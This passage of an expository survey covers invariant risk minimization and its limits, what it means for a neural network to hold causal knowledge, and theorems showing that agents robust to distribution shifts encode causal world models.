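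Ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the pooled data, produced networks that classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, evidently because they had learned the colours. Networks trained with invariant risk minimization scored 70.8% and 66.9%. Networks given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, so invariant risk minimization had removed most of the reliance on colour without anyone specifying which feature to ignore.

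The comparison was not quite fair. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original settings for invariant risk minimization were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while those for ordinary training were chosen arbitrarily. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original code on coloured digits divided into environments in two other ways, and found that invariant risk minimization had no advantage over ordinary training in either case.

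### Too few environments

With only two training environments, a network may find a combination of shortcuts that looks invariant even though each shortcut's relation to the label varies. Suppose that background and lighting both correlate with the label. In the first environment, the average background score is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the average lighting score is 0.5 for cows and −0.5 for camels. In the second environment, the two features swap averages. If the scores have the same spread everywhere, their sum has the same relation to the label in both environments. A third environment in which both features average 1 for cows would show that this relation is not invariant, because the sum would average 2 for cows instead of 1.5.

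Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, each example has some features whose relation to the label never changes and dₑ features whose relation to it varies between environments. If the input is a linear function of these features and the predictor is also linear, the solution to the original objective ignores all the varying features when there are more than dₑ environments. Otherwise, as long as the environments are not redundant, the best solution uses some varying features and has a lower error than the correct predictor, which ignores them all. An image may have a great many varying features, and few datasets have that many environments.

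For nonlinear networks, even a large number of environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that agrees with the correct one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no penalty. On inputs far from the training data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and nearly all its answers can be wrong if the correlations are reversed there. The penalty therefore permits such a predictor, though training might not find it.

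### A weakness in the practical objective

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which is that the practical objective can do worse than ordinary training. They used a simplified version of the coloured digits in which the input is just two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment, so shape is the better guide even in training. The original objective selects a predictor that uses only shape, with a test loss of 0.18. Ordinary training gives a test loss of 0.28. The practical objective with a very large λ gives 0.38, so the resulting predictor relies on colour even more than the one from ordinary training.

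The reason is that the penalty only measures whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce the loss. With labels coded as 1 and −1, the average label in the first training environment is about 0.95 when shape and colour both point to 1, and 0.38 when shape points to 1 and colour to −1. Minimising the practical objective gives predictions of 0.96 and 0.29. The first is slightly too high and the second is too low, but their effects on the derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier cancel out. They also cancel out in the second environment.

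More environments of the same kind don't solve this. Kamath and colleagues show that the practical objective selects the same predictor no matter how many environments are added in which colour contradicts the label less than 28% of the time. With real images and networks, the method did about as badly as ordinary training rather than worse. In the original coloured-digits task, the method did clearly better than ordinary training on average. But choosing the network that best met the objective on the training environments would have given a higher test loss than always predicting 0.

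### Performance on benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods under equal conditions, using a program called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time keeping one environment for testing. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 67.0%, and invariant risk minimization reached 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

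On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three possible test environments. For these scores, the networks' settings were chosen by performance on held-back data from the training environments. When the settings were chosen by performance in the test environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. People who deploy a network in a new environment usually have no labelled data from it, so the second pair of scores shows what the method could achieve with information that is normally missing.

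The averages are less informative about whether a method can discard a shortcut. In the other six collections, environments differ in features such as drawing style or the angle of a digit, which probably don't affect which label is right for a given image. If so, there is no reversed correlation to mislead ordinary training. On these tasks the benchmark mainly shows that looking for invariance did not improve accuracy.

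*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as "hard to beat", and cites the same pattern on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world data, and in federated learning, where the data stay on many separate devices. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. Invariant risk minimization remains a standard point of comparison. For example, *EmoPhone* (2026), which presents a dataset for recognising emotions from phones and wearable devices, calls it the "canonical" baseline of its type.

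One popular alternative, V-REx, penalises differences in error between environments. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe it as more stable in practice. But if the river were more erratic in one environment, V-REx would penalise even the correct rainfall predictor, because its errors would differ between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their negative results to this method. Cheng et al. add that researchers designed most of these methods to classify images or tables, and had not adapted them to fine-tuning text-generating language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about whether these methods work on language models.

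### Environments that differ only in irrelevant ways

The results of both invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization depend on how the environments differ. The table shows the result each would give for the river with unlimited data, using linear predictors and the original objective of invariant risk minimization. The first environment always has rainfall with variance 1 and a gauge with t = 0.5.

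| Second environment | Invariant causal prediction returns | Invariant risk minimization uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge painted a different colour | nothing | X₁ and X₂ |
| t = 2 | nothing | X₁ |
| Rainfall variance 4 | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ |
| Rainfall variance 4, t = 2 | X₁ | X₁ |
| Rainfall variance 4, t = 1.25 | X₁ | X₂ |

Painting the gauge changes what Woodward calls background conditions. It affects neither the river nor the reading, so every correlation between the three variables looks invariant. Invariant causal prediction therefore identifies no causes. Invariant risk minimization selects the most accurate predictor that passes the invariance test, and that predictor uses both variables. If someone later sets the gauge at random, this predictor's error rises from 0.33 to about 2.56. Adding a thousand environments that differ only in the gauge's colour would not change these results.

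When only the rainfall changes, invariant risk minimization again uses the gauge, because the gauge works the same way in both environments. An effect of Y can be just as invariant as a cause if no environment disturbs the mechanism that produces it. In the last row, the two changes happen to cancel out, so the slope of Y on X₂ is 0.8 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₂ because the errors grow from 0.4 to 1, but invariant risk minimization accepts it because it compares only the average.

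This counts against a claim by Naser (2025) in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*. Naser recommends training on several environments to find causal features, arguing that spurious correlations which happen to hold in all of them "can be easily distinguished" from causal relations by their behaviour under intervention. That is true if somebody carries out the intervention, for example by setting the gauge by hand. But if a correlation holds in every training environment, the training data do not show how it would behave under intervention, and Naser acknowledges that real interventions are often impossible or unethical. In an accompanying experiment with simulated data, prediction error fell in two new environments, but the experiment did not check which features the model had used.

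Experiments with coloured digits also show that the choice of environments matters more than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added one environment to the usual three. When colour matched the label in 70% of the new images, several methods still did far worse in the environment with reversed colours than in a typical one. When the new environment instead had mostly reversed colours, the gap nearly closed.

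Creating environments from a single dataset is also difficult. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which relations are invariant. Dividing the data by some variable can produce real differences, but dividing by the wrong variable destroys the relation we are looking for. For example, if we separated days with a high river from days with a low one, the same rainfall would go with different average river levels in the two groups. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the dividing variable is not an effect of Y, such as one whose value was set before Y.

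Whether an invariance found in training will hold elsewhere depends on how the new environments relate to the old ones. Kamath and colleagues consider families of environments governed by a parameter θ. If the probabilities are only known to change continuously with θ, an invariance can hold for every θ below 1/4 and fail above it. If they follow an analytic function, one whose behaviour over any short interval determines it everywhere, and the inputs and labels have finitely many values, then almost any two different environments are enough to identify exactly the predictors that are invariant throughout the family. The two-bit version of the coloured digits meets this condition by design, but researchers have to assume it for environments such as hospitals or countries. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare such assumptions to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody could prove but had so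 far resisted attempts to refute it.

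## What it means for a network to hold an invariant relation

A neural network that forecasts storms involves two causal systems. One is the weather, where air pressure moves the barometer and brings storms. The other is the network, where inputs determine activations, which determine the forecast. We can intervene on either, and a relation can be invariant in one but not the other.

A network is itself a structural causal model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat the input as the outside variables (the U terms) and each activation as a variable that a known function computes from earlier ones. To intervene, they overwrite an activation and let the later layers run as usual. Cartwright's toaster objection does not apply here, because a program can replace a single number and leave every other function unchanged. But McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not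 claim that networks form causal models of their training data, and even a network with random weights has causal relations between its activations.

### The barometer network

Let A = 1 mean that the air pressure is low and B = 1 that the barometer reads low. Suppose that a storm comes exactly when the pressure is low. The network receives A and B, copies them into two internal units a and b, and computes wₐa + w_b b. It forecasts a storm if the sum is above 0.5 and fair weather if it is below.

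In the training records the barometer is always accurate, so A = B every day, and any weights that add up to 1 give zero error. We can call the network with wₐ = 1 and w_b = 0 the pressure network, since it relies on pressure, and the one with the weights reversed the dial network. Ordinary training from weights of zero would produce neither. Because the two inputs are always equal, both weights would grow at the same rate and stop at 0.5.

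Suppose someone now sets the dial at random each day, with both positions equally likely. The pressure network is still right 100% of the time. The dial network is right only when the dial matches the pressure, which is 50% of the time. The network with equal weights outputs 0.5 whenever the dial and the pressure don't match, so on half the days it makes no forecast.

We can also intervene inside the dial network by flipping unit b between 0 and 1, which changes the forecast every time. The relation between b and the forecast is therefore invariant, even though pushing the real dial never causes a storm. The edit shows that the network uses b, its code for the reading, but not whether the reading causes storms, because the experiment doesn't involve the weather.

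Together, the two networks cover all four cases, in which a variable either causes storms or doesn't, and a network either uses that variable or doesn't.

| Variable | Causes storms? | Network | Flipping its unit changes the forecast | Accuracy with a random dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | yes | pressure network | always | 100% |
| Pressure | yes | dial network | never | 50% |
| Reading | no | dial network | always | 50% |
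| Reading | no | pressure network | never | 100% |

The dial network's unused pressure unit could easily mislead a researcher, because a probe can read the pressure from it perfectly. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of evidence to throwing block letters into a pond in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

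Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and probes can read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers edited the supposed board state in the activations, the predicted moves changed as expected. This ruled out a possibility described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), that the activations only record the moves so far and the probe has learned the rules and computes the board from those moves.

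### Three readings of "knowing"

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that the phrase "world model" often refers to an ambition rather than a well-specified object. It distinguishes a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next, from a representation of the relevant variables and from a causal model that supports interventions. The claim that a network knows that pressure causes storms is similarly ambiguous.

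Holding an invariant relation may mean only that the network gives correct answers under interventions. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, count a model as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right interventional fact, wherever it got that fact. To test this, we can ask the network what would happen under an intervention, or intervene ourselves and check its forecasts. The choice of intervention matters. If someone lowered the air pressure and the barometer followed, both networks would be right, so only an intervention on the dial can distinguish them.

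On a more demanding interpretation, the network must contain a variable that stands for pressure, and its forecast must depend on that variable as storms depend on pressure. Correct answers don't establish this directly. Some theorems let us infer internal structure from sufficiently good behaviour, but Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that these theorems don't show how the agent represents anything. The evidence has to include a probe that finds the variable and an edit that changes the forecast in the predicted way. The edit may be an interchange intervention, which copies in activations from another input. We also need to know from some other source that pressure causes storms. Otherwise, the dial network would pass the same test with its encoding of the dial reading.

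*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives a definition along these lines. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera films a living room. The network has a world model if we can split its computation into two steps. The first produces the robot's position on a simplified floor plan, and the second uses only that position to control the motors. The paper adds conditions to exclude models that follow trivially from the data or the task. The pressure network's model is trivial in this way because the network receives the pressure as an input and copies it. A network that had to work out the pressure from photographs of clouds would be a better candidate.

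The strictest interpretation is that a network holds an invariant relation only if it reuses one mechanism across contexts. Suppose a network forecasts storms at ten weather stations. It might compute "low pressure" in one unit that serves all ten, or in a separate unit for each. Its accuracy could be the same either way. We could test which it does by locating the unit on data from one station and flipping it while the network processes data from another. The forecast will change only if the two stations share the unit.

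Geiger and colleagues illustrate reuse with a puzzle in which a child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. A child who has solved it with shapes and faces might have an internal variable for "these two are the same". If so, the child should also solve it with arrows, by feeding them into that variable. A child who fails with arrows has at best a variable for sameness within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues rely on such generalisation partly because the intermediate reading can become too easy to satisfy. If we can translate activations into variables however we like, almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for it.

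Woodward accepts causal relations that hold only over small domains, such as the one between a newspaper's coverage and its readers' votes. His account therefore doesn't require a network to reuse the same unit across stations. A network with ten separate units, one per station, could hold ten narrow causal relations, but we would have no reason to expect a correct forecast at an eleventh station.

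### What an internal variable stands for

To interpret an internal variable as pressure, we need to say what makes it represent pressure rather than something else. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into an experiment. In one of her examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb.

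- **Information:** the activations must carry information about the property. A probe for parts of speech should succeed.
- **Use:** the system must use this information for its task. If we edit the activations so that all plausible probes become less certain about the part of speech, while probes for other properties report what they did before, the output should get worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations must be able to get the property wrong. If we shift them until the probes lean towards "noun" and BERT then accepts the sentence, it had misrepresented the word.

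Millière and Buckner connect such edits to Woodward's idea of an intervention, because each edit changes the information about one feature and leaves the rest intact. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that such experiments provide preliminary evidence that language models represent grammatical features, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

In the barometer network's training data, pressure and reading have the same value every day, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. Any edit that makes the pressure probes less certain does the same to the reading probes, which the test for use forbids. With no permissible edit, the test can't determine which property the network uses. If we add days on which the dial is wrong, a successful pressure probe has to read unit a and a successful reading probe has to read unit b. We can then edit the units separately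 and find that only b affects the dial network. Tests on activations therefore need data in which the suspected correlation doesn't hold, just as tests of behaviour do.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a representation one of cats and not of dogs or of "cat-shaped things". Philosophers disagree about the answer, and also about Harding's criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require that misrepresentation be possible, and it objects that defining use relative to a task makes claims about representation less general. This objection matters for causal knowledge because a network might use its pressure unit to forecast storms but not to answer questions about why they happen. Harding would then say the network represents pressure in the first task but not in the second.

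### A table of correct answers

A table that listed every possible intervention on a system with its correct result would give the right answer under every intervention. On the least demanding reading, it would therefore know every causal relation in the system, though most people would hesitate to say so. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about a student who finds a test's answer key online and copies it. They treat memorisation as the null hypothesis when assessing an AI system, partly because networks can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no principle to learn.

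One reason to hesitate is that the table has no variable for pressure. Changing one entry changes one answer, whereas changing a pressure variable would affect every answer that depends on pressure. The table would also be enormous, because an experimenter can leave each of n two-valued variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes 3ⁿ combinations. Twenty variables would need about 3.5 billion rows, while a structural causal model of the same system has only 20 functions. If one mechanism changed, the model would need one new function, but many rows of the table could become wrong.

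The table meets Woodward's criterion because it correctly describes how one variable would change if we changed another. The objection is that the table might give wrong answers if a new variable were added or a mechanism were altered.

Experiments can show whether a particular network resembles such a table. Millière and Buckner describe one by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones, then gradually developed a method that represents each number as a rotation and combines the two rotations. Their accuracy on new examples jumped only later, once training had removed the memorised answers. Correct answers on the training examples could not have shown this change, since memorisation was enough to produce them.

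### Causal parrots

Language models learn from text, which often reports the results of interventions. Zečević and colleagues give the example that someone can learn that altitude affects temperature either by analysing measurements from many cities and mountains or by reading Wikipedia. They see the second route as a loophole in the theorem that observational data alone cannot settle causal questions, because the data may contain statements about causes.

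Their formal version uses an example with the same structure as the barometer and the storm. In real data, a country's chocolate consumption correlates with its number of Nobel laureates per head (r = 0.791), and they attribute this to national wealth. In a simplified model, half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates. If someone forced a country to eat a lot of chocolate, its probability of having many laureates would be only 1/4, the same as for countries in general.

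Suppose a text describes the causal graph, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but none between chocolate and laureates. A reader who knows the overall share of countries with many laureates can work out that the answer is 1/4 without any experiment. Zečević and colleagues call a model that generates such descriptions a meta structural causal model, because its observational data contain answers to interventional questions about another model.

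"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. If so, language models are "causal parrots" that recite what people have written. The paper says that proving this would require tracing each fact to its source and showing that reciting it was the best strategy in training, which is infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult". It therefore tests only how often models answer correctly.

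One test consisted of 20 questions, such as whether A causes C, given that A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 100%. The answer key is debatable, because A might also affect C by a second path that cancels out the effect through B.

Zečević and colleagues also asked language models about pairs of variables from six datasets with known causal graphs. The answers were noisy, and GPT-3's changed considerably with the wording of the question. Wording is a background condition, so the answers of a model with a stable grasp of the relation should not depend on it.

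These results show that the older models were unreliable, but not that they were reciting their correct answers. GPT-4 scored 100% on the 20 questions, though it may have seen them in training. It also answered all six questions about chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". It can't have learned facts about these from an encyclopedia, but it could have learned a general pattern for answering questions about chains. GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

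*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* was more optimistic at the time, finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced correct causal arguments with high probability and outperformed existing methods. Zečević and colleagues replied that one popular benchmark of cause–effect pairs gives models only the names of the variables, and that its creators do not guarantee that all the answers are correct.

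Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that machine learning was stuck on observation, the lowest rung of his ladder of causation. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether this was still true. Pearl said the restriction no longer held, since text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers fire on the same signal. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the prisoner would have died even if one soldier had not fired. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model, and that it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He in effect denied that it reuses one mechanism across contexts, though he offered no systematic test. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, go further, arguing that models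 such as GPT-4 refute Pearl's criticism of AI, while structural causal models remain valuable.

The most direct experimental reply is *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023). They quote the claim that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess" from a closely related paper by Willig and colleagues. To test this, they trained an agent to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables whose causal graph changed every round. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn and then chose the best action for raising a target variable. In training, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's significantly better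 than those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

The agent can't have recited the link from D to E, because the link was absent from its training data. It had learned a way of discovering causes. But this doesn't show that a log of pressures and readings would have been enough, because the expert's demonstrations contained interventions and the agent had to carry out its own during the test.

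Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations in ordinary language helped agents generalise correctly from training data in which two factors were perfectly confounded. The barometer network has the same problem. It can't learn which input to use from any amount of data in which A = B, but it could if it were also told that the dial doesn't affect the weather. In a further experiment, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word generalised strategies for experimenting from a few examples that included explanations.

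*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) argues that a model might derive causal conclusions from correlations by formal reasoning, as well as know causal facts, and that the debate considers only the facts. It tests this with more than 200,000 examples, in which a model is given correlations and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Training on the examples improved performance, but the skill was not robust.

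Language models don't automatically recite memorised text either. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared how models classified causal sentences and paraphrases of them, and found no sign that memorised wording helped. With four options, the answers of Pythia and GPT-J had an entropy of about 1.3 to 1.4, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so these models were nearly guessing.

### Knowledge by testimony

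People also learn most causal facts from others. Few people who know that air gets colder with altitude have measured it. Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding a fact means having learned it from measurements rather than from reading an article. That fits poorly with their claim that the source of an interventional fact doesn't matter. It would also imply that most people don't understand most of the causal relations they rely on.

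Pearl compares language models to people taught by teachers who cannot experiment and learned from books themselves. He agrees that one can learn a lot about causes this way. He thinks humans differ because they are born with a causal model, or a template for one, and update it with what they hear. If he is right, humans and language models differ in how they use what they are told.

Suppose a guide tells a hiker that higher altitude causes lower temperatures. The hiker can infer, without being told, that a thermometer will show a lower temperature after a cable-car ride up the mountain, and that air-conditioning a house won't raise its altitude. Someone who could only repeat the guide's sentence could say how altitude affects temperature but couldn't answer questions about the thermometer or the house.

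Testimony and measurements can both mislead. Zečević and colleagues note that a model trained on text will learn false statements along with true ones, and the measurements in the log of readings and storms are misleading too. The source of a causal belief affects how far we should trust it, but none of the three readings of "knowing" refers to the source. We normally credit a hiker with causal knowledge when she correctly answers questions varied enough that she is unlikely to have memorised the answers, without editing her brain to see whether a single variable lies behind all of them.

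## What robustness to interventions proves about an agent

An agent that answers a few causal questions correctly may have memorised the answers, but memorisation becomes less plausible as the range of interventions widens. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that decides well under all interventions of a certain kind must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

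### The decision task

The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. For example, a doctor decides whether to give a patient a painkiller. How much the drug helps depends on which of two diseases the patient has, and the doctor can't observe this directly.

A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and its own:

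δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

The distribution shifts in the theorems are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f depends on no other variable. Examples are setting a variable to a constant, adding 5 to it or switching a two-valued variable to its opposite. An intervention that makes Y depend on X is not local. It would create a loop if Y already causes X, so we can't define it without knowing part of the causal graph. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions at random.

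The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it can't observe. It also has low regret when it loses some of its usual observations.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The decision doesn't alter anything in the environment that affects the utility. A weather forecast meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
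- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. Otherwise an agent could be robust without learning anything.
- The list of variables includes every common cause of the others, and whoever reconstructs the model knows the list and the utility function.

Telling the agent about the intervention makes the result stronger, even if a real agent wouldn't be told. An agent that can manage without this information could also manage with it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge that is necessary when the agent is told is therefore also necessary when it isn't.

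### Finding a probability from a decision

Suppose the agent guesses the value of a hidden variable X, which is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A correct guess has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0. The best guess is 1, but an observer can infer from this only that the probability that X is 1 is at least 0.5.

Suppose someone forces X to 0 with probability q and tells the agent what q is. The probability that X = 1 is then 0.7(1 − q). The best guess flips from 1 to 0 when this probability falls to 0.5, at q = 1 − 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.286. An observer who sees the flip can calculate the original probability that X = 1 as 0.5/(1 − 0.286) ≈ 0.7. To find the flip, Richens and Everitt draw many random values of q and count how often each decision occurs.

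The same method can detect causes. Let Z be another variable, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let X = 1 with probability 0.9 when Z = 1 and 0.5 when Z = 0. The overall probability that X = 1 is still 0.7. The observer sets Z and looks for the flip again.

| Intervention on Z | Flip if Z causes X | Flip if Z is only correlated with X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Z set to 1 | 0.444 | 0.286 |
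| Z set to 0 | 0 | 0.286 |

The right-hand column applies if X causes Z, or if a third variable causes both. Setting Z then has no effect on X, so the flip stays where it was. Records of X and Z could be identical in all these cases, but the agent's guesses under intervention differ.

In a larger environment, the reconstruction starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards to their causes. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that, to keep the utility high when the environment changes, an agent must account for how the utility's direct causes influence it, how those variables are influenced by their own causes, and so on. The observer tests whether one variable directly causes another by fixing all the remaining variables, so that no influence can pass through them.

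### The three theorems

The causal model in the theorems consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, its probabilities given its direct causes. Richens and Everitt prove three results about it:

- **Theorem 1:** if the agent's policies are optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, they determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly.
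- **Theorem 2:** if the policies have regret of at most δ, they determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
- **Theorem 3:** conversely, an exact causal model is enough to find optimal policies, and an approximate one is enough to find policies with low regret. This holds for any utility that depends on the same variables.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments. One exception is an environment where a variable affects only how widely another variable spreads around its average, and the best decision depends only on that average, so the influence can't be inferred from the agent's decisions. Such exceptions have probability zero if the environment's probabilities and utilities are drawn from a smooth distribution. But engineered and evolved systems sometimes have influences that cancel out, so a real environment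 may not be like a random draw.

Regret matters because an imperfect agent doesn't have to flip at exactly the right point. In the guessing game, an agent with regret of at most 0.1 could flip anywhere between about 0.214 and 0.357, so the observer could estimate the true probability of 0.7 as anything from 0.64 to 0.78. Z's influence would still be visible, because the flip would lie between 0.389 and 0.5 with Z set to 1, and between 0 and 0.1 with Z set to 0. If Z only moved the probability between 0.68 and 0.72, the two ranges would overlap and the observer might miss the arrow. The procedure in Theorem 2 leaves out doubtful arrows like this one, so its graph may be incomplete but contains no false arrows.

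Richens and Everitt tried the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables, one of which might cause the other. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, they recovered the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments. Guessing the direction of causation would be right half the time. The error appeared to grow more slowly than the regret bound.

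The program simulated these agents without training any networks. It calculated the best decision from the true model, then chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret bound. The simulation therefore shows that an observer can extract a causal model from an agent that meets the assumptions, but it does not show that training produces such agents.

### What the agent has learned

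Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Anyone who knew what the agent would do under every intervention could work out the model, and the model is enough to work out a good policy.

This doesn't mean the agent has a separate internal structure that we could identify as the model. To play the guessing game, an agent could store the number 0.286 and guess 1 whenever q is below it. In that case, 0.7 would appear nowhere inside the agent, because the observer calculates that number afterwards. The agent might also be unable to use the information for anything else, such as predicting how often X will be 1 in the next hundred cases.

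The theorems' premise is close to the weakest sense of "knowing", and they don't show that the network has an internal variable for the cause or a mechanism it reuses across contexts. A table of flip points would also satisfy the theorems. A network of limited size might not have room for such a table, but that depends on how networks store information, which the theorems make no assumptions about.

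Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", and by "understanding" they mean learning a causal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues are more cautious in a later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025). They say that their similar theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

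It also matters when the agent learns. A doctor could adapt to each intervention by trying treatments at random and keeping those that worked. The resulting policies would together contain the causal model, but the doctor would have learned it from the changed environments. Richens and Everitt therefore apply their claim about what an agent must already know to agents that adapt without retraining.

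The theorems show that an observer who sees only a single decision can still recover causal relations between variables that neither the observer nor the agent can see. This is a substantial result even if the premise is demanding. It is also a reply to the objection that the theorems are circular because deciding well under interventions already means getting interventional questions right.

Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to experiments that edit a network's representation of the world and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They argue that assuming the behaviour will match amounts to assuming a causal world model from the start. This is a fair criticism of researchers who assume the match, but not of those who make the edit and observe the behaviour.

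### Robustness to every intervention

Nobody can check directly that an agent meets the premise, because there are infinitely many mixtures of interventions and most real environments contain variables that no one can set. The theorems also don't cover distribution shifts that aren't interventions on existing variables, such as the arrival of a new variable or a change in which cases enter the data.

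The theorems are easier to apply in reverse. If an agent lacks a good causal model, then in almost all environments there must be some local intervention, or mixture of them, under which it does badly. For the network that forecasts storms from the barometer dial, setting the dial at random is such an intervention. We can't tell from the theorems which intervention will make a particular agent do badly, or whether it will ever occur in practice.

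Woodward's requirement is much weaker, since a causal relation only has to hold under some interventions. An agent could therefore know several causal relations in his sense and still not satisfy the premise. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts implies some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. How much it implies would depend on which shifts are in the set. For example, robustness to changes in the air pressure alone wouldn't distinguish the pressure network from the dial network.

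The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose that a label Y causes a feature X, and a network is trained only on records of the two. The records generally don't reveal the causal direction, but a network that was robust to interventions on both variables must have learned it. No training method can therefore guarantee such robustness from the records alone without further assumptions. Data from too few environments can also leave causal relations undetermined. Unlabelled examples from a changed environment can help, because if an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X, then Y must influence X. Experiments are needed to find out how robust trained networks actually are.

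### Decisions that affect the environment

The original theorems exclude agents that change their surroundings, as most agents do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions affect the utility through the environment. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an AI system that controls a sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and the utility is higher if the grass is wet but lower if the sprinkler was on.

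The reconstruction still relies on flip points. In one example, the decision affects a variable B, which may in turn affect A, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches A. The observer first sets B, so the decision can no longer act through it. With B set to 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, and the best decision flips when the probability of forcing A to 1 reaches 0.286. (Ceriscioli and Mohan give the flip as 5/7, the probability of leaving A alone.) With B set to 1, A is 1 with probability 0.9, so the best decision flips when the probability of forcing A to 0 reaches 0.444. The observer can tell from the different flip points that B affects A.

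The workshop version removes one restriction on the agent but requires the observer to have a good deal of causal knowledge in advance. The observer must know which variables affect the decision, which variables the decision affects, what else affects those, and all the arrows between them. The observer also needs the probabilities for the variables that the decision affects. In the sprinkler example, the observer must already know the whole graph and has only the probabilities of the month and of rain left to discover.

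### Changing the goal instead of the environment

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goal. Their agent observes everything, acts step by step and pursues goals made up of up to n subgoals in sequence. Its failure rate is δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

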